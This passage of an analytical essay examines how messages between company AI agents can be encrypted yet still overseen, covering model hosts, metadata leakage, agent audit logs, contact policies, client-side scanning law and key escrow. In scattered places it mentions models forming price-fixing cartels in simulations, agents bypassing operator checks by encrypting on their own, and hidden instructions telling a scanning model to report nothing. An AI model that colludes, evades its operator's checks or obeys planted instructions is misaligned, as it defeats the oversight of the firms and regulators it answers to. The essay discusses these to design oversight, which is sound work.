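The host often learns more than a relay would learn from unencrypted messages. Many model interfaces keep no memory between requests, so the agent's software resends the whole conversation and the agent's instructions each time. A single request from the buying agent could contain the supplier's offers, the manufacturer's replies, and the manufacturer's private instructions on when to walk away. If the supplier uses the same host, the host receives both sides' private instructions. Neither MLS nor the Double Ratchet can restrict what the host does with those instructions, though a contract can.

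A company that runs the rest of the agent can also read its messages. MLS keeps gateways and brokers from reading them, but the company's computers hold the agent's keys in memory. Trusted execution environments, which hide data from a machine's owner, could in principle prevent this access.

A regulator could get readable messages from the model hosts, which are probably few and large, instead of from the relay. Because the hosts can read the messages, firms that see "end-to-end encrypted" on a vendor's website may still know little about who can read their negotiations.

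Some agents don't need to read the data they carry, so the endpoint can be the person who receives the data instead of the agent. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at J.P. Morgan. In its simpler form, every cell in a database has an access policy. When an agent looks up a value, a separate tool encrypts it with a key that matches the policy before the agent gets it. The agent passes on the ciphertext, and only a person with the right role can decrypt it. In one example, an agent confuses two employees called Aron and Aaron and sends a manager Aaron's salary instead of Aron's. The manager can't decrypt it, because the tool encrypted it for Aaron's manager.

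This also protects data that passes through other agents. If agent 1 asks agent 5 for a loan applicant's credit score through agents 2, 3 and 4, those three handle only ciphertext. Karthikeyan and colleagues tested the system on 914 scenarios in 14 classes, which included passing data through intermediaries, impersonation and prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent). The agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% of scenarios, and private data stayed protected in all of them. These figures combine all 14 classes, so they don't show how well the agents handled relayed requests.

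The 100% figure is not very surprising, because the encryption doesn't depend on what the agent decides, so an agent's mistake produces a useless answer rather than a leak. The guarantee covers only data that somebody has tagged with a policy, and it holds only if the policy is right. The design also gives a lot of power to whoever runs the key system, since they hold the master key and can generate a key for any role.

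The approach works for a credit score that agents only need to deliver. It's less useful in a negotiation, where the buying agent has to know the price to respond to it. AgentCrypt has another level where agents compute on private data, but in its standard form the agent sees the raw values and the system encrypts only the result. Keeping the values hidden throughout requires fully homomorphic encryption, which Karthikeyan and colleagues offer as an option.

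### What metadata reveals about encrypted agents

Dangol's June 2026 paper assumes that encryption hides message content perfectly and studies what an observer can still infer. Agents often advertise what they do, so an agent's list of contacts can reveal what it is working on. In one of Dangol's examples, an agent looks up a sanctions-screening service and then calls one agent that settles payments and another that reviews contracts. An observer who sees these contacts can infer that a cross-border deal is probably under way before it is completed.

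Dangol also tested whether an observer could exploit such knowledge. In a live testbed, an adversary that saw only metadata tried to recognise a workflow from its opening and take a competing action first. It won nearly every contested round across three kinds of attack. On a labelled set of traffic, Dangol measured the observer's capture ratio, which depends on how often it is right about the workflows it is most confident about. The observer scored 0.63 with the full metadata and 0.41, about two-thirds as much, with only the first fifth of each workflow.

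Dangol found that traffic between microservices, the small programs that make up many large websites, was at least as easy to classify as traffic between agents. But microservices usually run inside one company, which already has the data. Agents from different firms communicate across networks and relays that neither firm owns, so third parties can observe their traffic.

AgentMesh exposes more than Dangol's observer sees, because its relay also receives the KNOCK's description and the turn numbers. The registry can see who searches for which capabilities, who fetches whose keys, and when each agent was last online. A regulator, or a relay owner who wanted to trade on these records, could learn a good deal from them without decrypting anything. An order for "metadata only" may therefore be quite intrusive when it covers agents that do business.

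Overseers may not always have this metadata. Dangol evaluated transports that hide who contacts whom and found that a full set of such protections pushed the classifier's success down towards chance, but used more bandwidth. SLIM hides message content from its nodes but still routes by a persistent name, so it doesn't provide this protection. If agent developers do adopt metadata protection, a relay would have very little information to give anyone.

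### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

Forward secrecy protects old messages against stolen keys, but not against someone who can solve the underlying mathematical problem, because the public keys are sent with the ciphertext. Two announcements in early December 2026 raised this possibility, and news coverage often confused the two.

The first concerned lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These are US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results found by an internal Claude model, including a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), a round-up by the anoni.net community, Cloudflare estimated that the new algorithms need at least billions of error-corrected qubits. Today's machines have thousands.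 Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) explain in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* that the result appears only at impractically large key sizes. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. None of the three agent designs uses lattices yet, so this result doesn't affect them.

The second is more serious. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers,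 and pose no immediate threat to the public. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods.

Outsiders have had to guess from the NSA's wording. The agency asked operators to look for specific algorithms, including EdDSA signatures and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". That would include P-256, which is common on the web, as well as X25519 and its signature counterpart, Ed25519. His main evidence is that the NSA still accepts RSA and the larger P-384 as stopgaps. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin also concludes that some curves are no longer strong enough.

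Hurst (2026) is less convinced in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so a new advisory would probably make the same choices whether or not anyone had found an attack. This is a good objection to reading so much into the list, but it doesn't explain why Google then announced, in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. It's hard to see why Google would force that change on the web in about three months if it thought P-256 was secure, although it may just be following the NSA.

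Valsorda's reading therefore seems more likely than not to be correct for P-256. It's less certain for X25519 and Ed25519, which use a different curve of about the same size. An attack on 256-bit curves in general would work on both curves, but one that exploits something particular to P-256 might not. As of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use.

The agent protocols depend heavily on the doubtful algorithms:

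| Design | Key agreement | Signatures | Way to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentMesh | X25519 only | Ed25519 only | ML-KEM planned for version 3 |
| Chapman's draft | X25519 in the mandatory set | Ed25519 | Other MLS algorithms allowed, but the identity check works only with Ed25519 |
| SLIM | Depends on its MLS settings | Depends on its MLS settings | Other MLS algorithms, including P-384 and P-521 |

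AGNTCY's launch announcement for SLIM doesn't list the algorithms SLIM uses. The MLS standard requires all implementations to support the X25519 and Ed25519 set, so SLIM includes at least that one. The standard also defines sets based on P-384 and P-521, which makes MLS easier to switch to other algorithms than AgentMesh. Chapman's draft loses some of this flexibility because an agent's identity is its Ed25519 key, and he hasn't yet specified how to link that identity to any other kind of signing key.

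Signal has already fixed its key agreement by replacing X3DH with PQXDH, which combines X25519 with a post-quantum algorithm so that an attacker has to break both. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the agency's urgency because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. A hybrid such as PQXDH is a sensible answer to that concern too. Microsoft plans to add post-quantum keys only after it has added groups, but it should probably add the keys first.

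If X25519 turns out to be weak, the relay is best placed to exploit the weakness. Agents may connect to it over TLS with a hybrid key exchange, which would still protect the messages from someone tapping the cable. But the relay removes the TLS layer and holds the inner ciphertext, which only X25519 protects. If it has kept copies, it could then read them or give them to someone who can.

The Double Ratchet would make this require a lot of computation. To recover an AgentMesh session key, an attacker would have to break the buyer's ephemeral key and one other key. The attacker would also need the public one-time key, which the registry handed out and the relay never saw. After that, the attacker would have to break roughly one more key for each round of the conversation. The protection this gives depends on how much computation each break takes and whether one computation can be reused for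 many keys, and Anthropic and OpenAI haven't disclosed either.

Weak signatures would cause a different problem, because Chapman's signed messages are supposed to serve as evidence for years. In a live session, a forgery matters only if the attacker can produce it during the session. But if someone can forge Ed25519 signatures in 2030, they can produce a quotation dated 2026 that passes every signature check, and a supplier could plausibly deny having signed its real ones. A firm that wants today's quotations to remain credible as evidence could have an outside party timestamp a hash of each one now and sign the timestamp with a post-quantum algorithm.

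## Inspecting messages before encryption or after decryption

An operator can read its own agent's messages without weakening the encryption, because its computers hold each message as plaintext before encrypting it or after decrypting it. If the manufacturer in the bracket negotiation saves a copy of the plaintext, the keys, the algorithm and the ciphertext stay the same. No one else receives a key, and the relay gets no additional information.

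The supplier can't prevent or detect this, but it loses little, since it was sending its offers to the manufacturer anyway. The main burden falls on the manufacturer, which now has to protect a store of readable messages. Forward secrecy doesn't protect these saved copies, because a thief can read them without the keys.

### What AgentMesh checks and logs

Microsoft designed AgentMesh to allow this kind of inspection. Its toolkit applies the operator's policies to each outgoing message before encrypting it, and to each incoming message after decrypting it but before passing it to the agent. Both are good points for a check because the software can still block the message, but as specified, neither check examines the message text.

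The check before sending receives the names of the sender and recipient, the purpose stated in the KNOCK that opened the session, a message number and the age of the session. With these facts, the manufacturer could stop its buying agent from writing to a company that isn't an approved supplier or continuing a session for more than an hour, but not from attaching the wrong drawing. It would even struggle to enforce a limit of 100 messages per session, because the message number restarts each time the turn passes between the agents.

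The check after receiving gets the two names and a SHA-256 hash of the text, a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing one character of a message changes the whole hash, so the manufacturer could recognise only messages it already had exact copies of. Because the hash covers the entire message, it wouldn't match if a hostile agent sent a malicious file the manufacturer knew of with a new greeting.

The audit entry records the message's direction, the two agents, the message and session identifiers, the policy decision and the time. It does not contain the text or the hash. An auditor could use these entries to count missing messages, but if the manufacturer produced the text of an offer, the log would not link that text to an entry.

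An operator who wants to know what its agent is writing can easily include the text in its checks, since each check takes a list of fields and the operator can add one. Evaluating the text is harder. Simple rules are enough for some purposes. For instance, the manufacturer could list the exact hashes of the drawings it has approved for this supplier and block every other attachment. Any edit to an approved drawing would change its hash, so the altered file would be blocked. A list of forbidden files would be less effective, because a small edit would get a file past it. No such rule can detect an offer to fix prices, so the operator needs a person or a language model to read the messages for those.

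Anyone inspecting a message also needs to see the earlier ones. "Same as last month?" and "Agreed" are harmless alone, but together they could renew a cartel. The toolkit evaluates messages individually rather than as a sequence, which Microsoft lists as a known limitation.

The log should also contain the text of each message, preferably encrypted with a key the agent doesn't hold and scheduled for deletion on a set date. If the operator deposits a hash of each message with an outside party, an auditor can later confirm that nobody has edited the saved copies.

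Finally, the operator has to make sure the agent can't bypass the checks. An agent that can run code on the machine holding its keys could, in principle, encrypt and send a message by itself. The operator can prevent this by giving the keys and the network connection to a separate program that the agent can't change.

Some products avoid most of this work by decrypting everything on a central server. TrueWatch's *obs-agent Message Link Encryption* describes one called Beak, which sits between people and an agent running on their own machines. Messages between Beak and the agent are encrypted, but Beak keeps a plaintext history for search and audit. The messages include the agent's reasoning, plans and tool calls, the kind of evidence that was most revealing in the collusion experiments. TrueWatch says that this is not full end-to-end encryption, and that search and audit would need a redesign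 if it were. The trade-off seems reasonable for a company that runs Beak itself, but if another firm ran it, that firm could read all the messages.

### Controlling who may make contact

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) limits who may contact an agent and how often, rather than inspecting messages. Each agent's owner writes a policy, which a central registry called the Provider enforces.

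Suppose the supplier registers its selling agent with SAGA, uploads a batch of one-time public keys, and writes a contact policy. Each rule specifies a pattern for matching agents and a budget of keys for them. The supplier might allow 15 keys for the manufacturer's buying agent and five for any other agent at the manufacturer. If several rules match a caller, the most specific one applies, and if none does, the caller gets no keys.

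A first contact then goes as follows:

1. The buying agent asks the Provider for the selling agent. The Provider checks the policy and the remaining budget, then returns the selling agent's address and a single one-time key.
2. The buying agent connects directly to the selling agent over TLS and presents the key.
3. Both agents compute a shared secret by a Diffie-Hellman exchange between the one-time key and the buyer's long-term access key.
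4. The selling agent issues a token, encrypted under that secret, which contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the buyer's public access key.
5. The buying agent attaches the token to every request. The selling agent refuses a token that has expired, reached its limit or come from a different agent.

When the token runs out, the buying agent has to get another key from the Provider. With 15 keys and ten requests per token, it can make at most 150 requests before the supplier has to extend the budget.

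The Provider never carries the messages. The agents connect directly, with no relay to terminate the TLS connection, so ordinary TLS protects the messages end to end. However, every agent needs a public internet address, which many firms would be reluctant to give an agent behind their firewall.

Syros and colleagues ran eight attacks against SAGA. It blocked seven, including one in which an agent reused a token issued to another agent and one in which an agent tried to register copies of itself. In the eighth, a malicious agent with a valid token could communicate until the token expired, which is how they intended SAGA to work. SAGA limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but it can't detect that damage.

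That makes it a poor tool against collusion, because two suppliers who want their agents to talk can add each other to their policies. The policies also govern only incoming contact, so the manufacturer can't use its own policy to stop its buying agent from approaching strangers. A regulator might still want the Provider's records, which show who asked to contact whom and when.

SAGA adds very little delay. For *m* requests with tokens good for *Q* requests each, Syros and colleagues model the added time as

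(*round trip to the Provider* + *cryptography*) × ⌈*m*/*Q*⌉

where the cryptography takes about 7 milliseconds and the brackets mean rounding up. They timed three tasks with one agent in Asia, the other in Europe and the Provider on the US West Coast. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each. Scheduling a meeting took about 51 seconds in all, an expense report 28 seconds and a blog post six minutes, and the language models accounted for nearly all of that. The overhead was therefore about 0.3%, 0.6% and 0.05%. (Syros and colleagues give "less than 0.6%" for the calendar task, but by their own timings that figure fits the expense report.)

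The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen-2.5. With a newer model ten times as fast, SAGA would still account for only about 4% of the time spent on the expense report. A negotiation of 100 requests would need ten trips to the Provider, which would add less than two seconds if each trip takes 0.165 seconds, as the formula suggests.

### Client-side scanning

An outsider can also have messages checked at the endpoint. In client-side scanning, software on a person's device examines content before encryption or after decryption and reports anything suspicious to a third party. This happens at the same point as the manufacturer's own checks, but someone other than the manufacturer decides what to look for.

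Almost all of the argument about client-side scanning concerns child sexual abuse images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Scanners use perceptual hashes to find images that investigators have already catalogued. Unlike SHA-256 hashes, these are similar for similar pictures, so a resized or slightly edited copy still matches. Finding new images or grooming requires a classifier, a model that estimates whether content is abusive.

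Apple announced the best-known plan in August 2021. iPhones would compare photos with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's storage service. Apple's staff would review an account once it passed a set number of matches. Critics objected that governments could demand additions to the list. Apple postponed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022.

Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, wondered whether Apple's Communication Safety feature would satisfy the European Union's proposed rules. A reader replied that the feature tries to stop children from sending and receiving nudity, whereas the EU wants to catch adults who share abuse images. This difference also matters for encryption, because a scanner that only warns the device's user keeps the conversation between its two ends, while one that reports to an outsider gives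 a third party access to it.

### The European dispute over scanning

EU law protects the confidentiality of messages, so a messaging company needs an exemption, or derogation, to scan them for abuse. The previous exemption expired on 3 April 2026. In July, Parliament and the member states agreed on a replacement that lasts until 3 April 2028. Companies may scan under it but don't have to. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently scan messages, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

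The derogation text in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" seem to rule out client-side scanning too, since they cover a message that a phone is about to encrypt. France voted for the derogation but complained, in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), that this wording was "very broad".

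The derogation also sets conditions that would suit other kinds of scanning. A person must confirm any suspected new image or grooming before the company reports it. Companies must publish their false-alarm rates and delete the data within 12 months. One condition would be hard to apply to agents. Software that scans text may look for suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out what the text is about, so a language model that checks negotiations for price-fixing could not comply.

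The dispute of December 2026 is about the permanent law that would replace the derogation. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan, even on encrypted services. Denmark tried to revive compulsory scanning in 2025 while it chaired the member states' negotiations, but gave up that autumn after several states objected, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. The negotiators have since argued mainly about whether companies may scan all users voluntarily or must scan only suspects, a choice Meister identified in June in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026). Parliament wants only suspects scanned, with a judge's approval. At least nine member states want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning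 in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

In June the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law. On 1 December, however, the French outlet Contexte published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which now chairs the member states' side. Reuter reports that the German Bar Association warned that the proposal would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, which could permit client-side scanning. Removing that protection would not in itself authorise such scanning, so the effect would depend on the rest of the final text. The negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, but as of 5 December they had not reached a deal. Without a deal, the July derogation stays in force.

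Supporters of detection mainly argue that it helps police. Up to 80% of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse start with a report from an online company, according to EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*. When the old derogation was about to lapse, Europol's director expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, as Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported. Nearly 250 children's rights organisations also warned about the lapse. According to the Council's text, voluntary scanning helps to identify and rescue victims and to stop images from spreading further.

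The 80% figure shows how much police depend on the reports now, but not how many of these cases they would have found in other ways. Supporters care about encryption because most of these reports could disappear if messaging companies encrypt everything and nobody scans the devices. Javier Zarzalejos of the centre-right EPP Group wants a permanent law that leaves "no blind spots", as he put it in the group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*.

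By 1 December, 594 scientists from 34 countries had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter against scanning everyone's messages. They make several separate objections:

- **Errors.** They know of no way to build a reliable detector of new images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent.
- **Attacks.** Perceptual hashes are less precise and less secure than their makers claimed. Offenders can evade them, and attackers can create innocent-looking files that match, which could lead to false accusations against hundreds of thousands of people.
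- **Control.** Client-side scanning puts software on a device that its user doesn't control and that can expose messages to a third party.
- **Misuse.** A government could redirect the same scanner at other content, such as memes that criticise it.
- **Chilling effects.** People who know that software is checking their messages may stop writing things that are perfectly legal.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, maintains that matching known images is effective and respects privacy. The two sides may be describing different users, since hash matching can catch many offenders who take no precautions but still fail against someone who tries to defeat it. The objection about errors is harder to answer, and governments shared it. When the Danish presidency of the EU Council proposed dropping compulsory scanning in 2025, its note recorded doubts that accurate detection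 technology was available, according to Agence Europe's *Online child abuse content Danish Presidency of EU Council gets green light*.

### How false alarms add up

When harmful messages are rare, even a scanner with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service carries 10 million messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its scanner detects 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It produces 0.95 × 100 = 95 true alerts and 0.01 × 9,999,900 = 99,999 false ones, so about one alert in 1,050 is true.

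In general, if a fraction *p* of messages is harmful, the scanner detects a fraction *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, then the share of alerts that are genuine is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table varies the example, with *d* at 95% throughout.

| What the scanner checks | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million messages, 100 harmful | 1% | 95 | 99,999 | 1 in about 1,050 |
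| The same | 0.1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 1 in about 106 |
| The same | 0.001% | 95 | about 100 | about 1 in 2 |
| 10,000 messages from suspects, 500 harmful | 1% | 475 | 95 | 5 in 6 |

Catching more of the harmful messages barely helps, because even a perfect detection rate would add only five true alerts and would not reduce the false ones. For half the alerts to be genuine, the scanner would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000.

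Human review doesn't remove the problem either. At two minutes per alert, reviewing the alerts in the first row would take over 3,300 hours of work a day, or more than 400 full-time reviewers. The reviewers would keep most false reports from reaching the police, but they would have to read about 100,000 innocent messages a day. A second, more accurate model could do much of this work. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, a 1% false-alarm rate would cut the false alerts to about 1,000. In practice, the two models would probably wrongly flag many of the same messages.

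The last row is the best argument for scanning only suspects. The scanner is as accurate as in the first row, but it checks a group in which harmful messages are common. The 5% figure is invented, and a regulator with weak grounds for suspicion would get a worse result. But some groups of agents might well reach 5%, given how readily some models formed cartels in Andon Labs' simulations.

### Which objections apply to company agents

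If a scanner wrongly flags the bracket negotiation, a reviewer sees a confidential drawing and the manufacturer's €14 price ceiling. This is less intimate than a stranger seeing a wrongly flagged family photo, but it can be expensive. It also can't be undone, because a reviewer who later goes to work for a rival supplier will still remember the price.

Such exposures are likely when agents exchange many messages. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a negotiation of 212 harmless messages would produce about two false alarms on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²¹², or 88%. An outside body that scanned company agents with this false-alarm rate would therefore read part of most negotiations of this length. The scientists' privacy objection applies in full to agents that carry private information, such as a citizen's agent dealing with a government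 office.

If the scanner belongs to the manufacturer, a false alarm does much less harm, because the reviewer is an employee looking at the company's own drawing. The supplier's confidential offers may reach more people inside the manufacturer than the supplier expected, though a contract can limit this. Messages may also reveal what employees have been doing, and employee monitoring law restricts how an employer may use that information. Otherwise, false alarms mostly take up staff time and delay messages, so an operator can reasonably use a scanner that would be unacceptable if a government ran it.

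The objection about control mostly doesn't apply here either, because the manufacturer chose the scanner, sets its rules and can switch it off. A firm that rents its agent is closer to the phone owner's position, since the vendor decides what the scanner looks for.

The same control makes the scanner unreliable for anyone else. A supplier that profits from a cartel can set its scanner to look for leaked drawings and ignore messages about prices. A rule requiring companies to install a regulator's scanner would be harder to enforce than a similar rule for phones, because few people can remove something that Apple has built into the iPhone's operating system. A company controls the servers its agents run on, so a dishonest one could delete the scanner or send sensitive messages from another program, and compulsory scanning would mostly inspect honest firms.

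Misuse of scanning is at least as serious a worry with agents. Unlike a list of image hashes, which can only find copies of those images, a language model that looks for price-fixing can look for something else as soon as somebody edits its instructions, and the companies whose messages it reads may never find out. That is a reason to record any outside scanner's instructions and let the companies, or a court, inspect them.

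Attacks on the scanner are probably easier too. Hash matching is of little use because there is no catalogue of known price-fixing messages and agents can word the same offer in many ways, so the scanner would have to rely on classifiers, which have higher error rates. A hostile agent could also frame a competitor by sending it an unprompted offer to fix prices, which the competitor's scanner would flag. A reviewer would have to read the reply to see whether the competitor accepted, so a scanner that checks each message separately would be especially easy to exploit. If the scanner is a language model, a message could also contain hidden instructions to report nothing.

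The chilling effect of monitoring is different for software agents than for people. Agrawal and colleagues found that monitored sellers traded at lower prices, at least when nobody was pressing them for profit, and a competition authority would welcome that effect. Monitoring could also make an agent too cautious to ask a supplier legal questions about price, though the experiment wasn't designed to measure this.

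The most promising version for regulators is court-approved inspection of named suspects, which Parliament and the scientists both accept for people. A competition authority can identify suspects from asking prices and sales, without reading any messages, and then ask a court for permission to inspect only those sellers' messages at the endpoint. The operators would usually have to help, so this wouldn't suit police who need to keep an investigation secret.

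## Giving a third party the means to decrypt

Police who want to read two suppliers' messages without telling either firm can't ask the operators for help, so they need access through a third party. Governments have asked for this kind of exceptional access to human communications for more than thirty years. Under their proposals, a third party would hold copies of the keys, an extra participant would join the conversation, or a provider would have to remain able to decrypt messages. Companies and auditors could use some of the same methods on agent traffic, though for different reasons.

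### The Clipper chip

In key escrow, a third party holds decryption keys, or parts of them, for use under set conditions. The best-known attempt at this was the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the US government announced in April 1993. The NSA designed it so that police with a court order could decrypt any call it protected.

Each chip had a serial number and a permanent 80-bit unit key *U*. For every call, the two phones agreed on a new session key *S*. The chip then sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field along with the encrypted speech:

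*E*(*F*, *E*(*U*, *S*) ‖ serial number ‖ checksum)

*F* was a "family key" that all the chips shared, and ‖ means the pieces are joined end to end. The receiving chip tested the checksum and would not decrypt the call if the checksum was wrong, so users couldn't simply leave the field out.

Police tapping the line would record the field, remove the outer layer with *F* and read the serial number. They would then take the number and a court order to two escrow agents, NIST and an office of the Treasury Department, which each held one of two strings, *U*₁ and *U*₂. The government chose the strings so that comparing them bit by bit, and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, produces *U*. For example, 0110 and 1101 produce 1011. An agent could learn nothing about *U* from one string alone, whereas an agent given the first or second 40 bits of *U* would have had only the other 40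 left to guess. With both strings, police could compute *U*, use it to recover *S*, and decrypt the call.

The unit key never changed, so once police had it they could decrypt every call that phone had made or would make. Only official procedures limited them to the dates in the court order. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could defeat the escrow system. Few people bought Clipper phones, and within a few years the government was instead offering software makers looser export rules if they arranged for key recovery.

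The agents in the bracket negotiation could set up escrow without special chips by attaching a field to every message containing that message's key, encrypted with the public key of an escrow body. This would work even with forward secrecy, because the field preserves a copy of the key that the agents later delete. But anyone who stole the escrow body's private key could open every message that carries the field. The escrow body could limit the damage by using a new key each month and destroying each one after a year.

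Operators could also cheat by filling the field with random bytes, which the relay can't distinguish from a genuine field. The receiving agent could be built to check the field, since it has the message key, but the operators of two colluding agents would turn that check off. They could also encrypt each message with their own key before passing it to the approved software, so that the escrow body would decrypt the outer layer and find more ciphertext.

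### Splitting a key among custodians

If either of Clipper's escrow agents had lost its part of a key, nobody could have recovered that key. Adi Shamir had already published a better method in "How to Share a Secret" (1979). It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one doesn't.

Suppose the secret is 7. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 5, and uses the line

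*f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x* modulo 17

where "modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The first custodian receives *f*(1) = 12. The second receives *f*(2), which is 17 and leaves a remainder of 0. The third receives *f*(3), which is 22 and leaves 5. The secret is *f*(0), the point where the line starts, and no custodian receives it.

Any two custodians can work it out. The second and third hold 0 and 5, one step apart, so the slope is 5. Going back two steps from the second custodian's 0 gives −10, which is 7 modulo 17. The first and third hold 12 and 5, two steps apart. The difference is −7, or 10 modulo 17, so the slope is again 5, and going back one step from 12 gives 7.

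One custodian alone learns nothing about the secret. The first knows that the line passes through 12 at *x* = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12, and if it were 3, the slope would be 9. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely. Real systems do the same arithmetic with a prime number large enough to hold a 256-bit key. To require *k* custodians instead of two, they replace the line with a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, which *k* points determine.

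Sharing protects against both theft and loss. Suppose that each custodian has a 1% chance each year of having its share stolen and a 1% chance of losing it, and that all these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can recover the key | Chance that nobody can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 1% | 1% |
| Two custodians, both needed | 0.01% | about 2% |
| Three custodians, any two needed | about 0.03% | about 0.03% |

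The real benefit is likely to be smaller, because the risks are not independent. Three custodians that run the same software share its flaws, so one attack may work on all of them. If the custodians recover the key on one computer, a thief who controls that computer gets the whole key. They can avoid this with threshold decryption, in which each custodian does part of the decryption with its own share and nobody assembles the key. Neither method helps if someone tricks the custodians into cooperating or wrongly orders them to.

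### A hidden listener and a visible auditor

In the November 2018 Lawfare essay "Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate", Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested a way to get access without escrowed keys. They pointed out that a messaging provider usually runs the system that tells each app who is in a conversation and which keys they use. The provider could therefore silently add the police as another participant.

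In the bracket negotiation, the buying agent would ask a registry for the supplier's key and receive two keys, one of which belongs to the police. Its software would encrypt every message for both. If the software normally displays or logs the recipients, the provider would also have to change it to hide the extra one. The encryption would work as designed, but the manufacturer would be wrong about who could decrypt the messages.

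Levy and Robinson compared this to the crocodile clips that police used to attach to telephone wires. It has advantages over escrow. There's no master key to steal, each conversation needs a separate decision, and the police can read only what the agents send after the listener is added. In May 2019, 47 organisations, companies and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, signed an open letter opposing the proposal. They argued that providers would have to mislead their users about who was in a conversation, and that users would then have less reason to trust any identity the app showed them. An attacker who broke into the provider's identity system could also add listeners. Levy replied that the proposal was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion.

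Some providers have since made such additions easier to detect. In 2023, WhatsApp and Apple introduced key transparency, which lets apps check a contact's keys against a log that the provider can't quietly change.

Secretly adding a listener to an MLS group is also hard. The membership list is one of the inputs to each epoch's keys, so members whose software has different lists get different keys and can't read each other's messages. A relay therefore can't add a listener unless the members' software processes the change. The police would need that software to hide the new entry, or they would need whoever vouches for identities to present the police's key as the supplier's second device.

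Software agents may detect a secretly added recipient more reliably than people do. Many people ignore notices that a contact's security code has changed, but an agent's software can check every recipient's key against an approved set before sending each message, and stop if it finds a key that isn't in the set. However, whoever controls the software can remove this check, so it gives a firm that rents its agent from a vendor little protection against an order served on that vendor.

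The same membership list makes it easy to add an auditor openly. Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier agree to let an auditor's software join their negotiation as a third member and to remove it when the audit ends. Like any member, it can read only what the agents send while it is in the group. It collects the messages itself, so the manufacturer can't edit or withhold them afterwards.

A visible auditor still has drawbacks. Its computer is a third endpoint from which a thief could take the drawing. Ordinary MLS members can also send messages and propose changes to the group, so the other agents need rules that make them ignore both when they come from the auditor. The supplier must consent too, and it may not want an auditor chosen and paid by the manufacturer to see its offers.

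This arrangement works for two firms that want to show good conduct, but it is nearly useless against a cartel. Two suppliers could hold harmless conversations in the audited group and fix prices in a second group that the auditor doesn't know about.

### Apple and the British notice

Under the third design, a government orders a provider to keep the ability to decrypt and mostly leaves the method to the provider. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a telecommunications operator a "technical capability notice". The notice obliges the operator to build and maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, which can include the ability to remove encryption that the operator applied. As Keenan and Basri explain in *The Ticker Tape* (2026), the notice does not itself authorise surveillance. The operator can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory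 Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases, but it can't reveal the notice without permission.

In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice. It reportedly demanded access to data that users anywhere in the world had protected with Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's own devices. Apple then stopped offering the setting in the UK. According to Apple, this left ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes, without the option of end-to-end encryption. Another 15 kinds stayed end-to-end encrypted by default, as did iMessage and FaceTime. Apple couldn't switch the setting off for existing users, so it said they would have to do that themselves to keep using their iCloud accounts.

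The legal case has moved slowly, partly because the government wanted to keep it secret. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges who heard the latest stage, give most of its history in their judgment:

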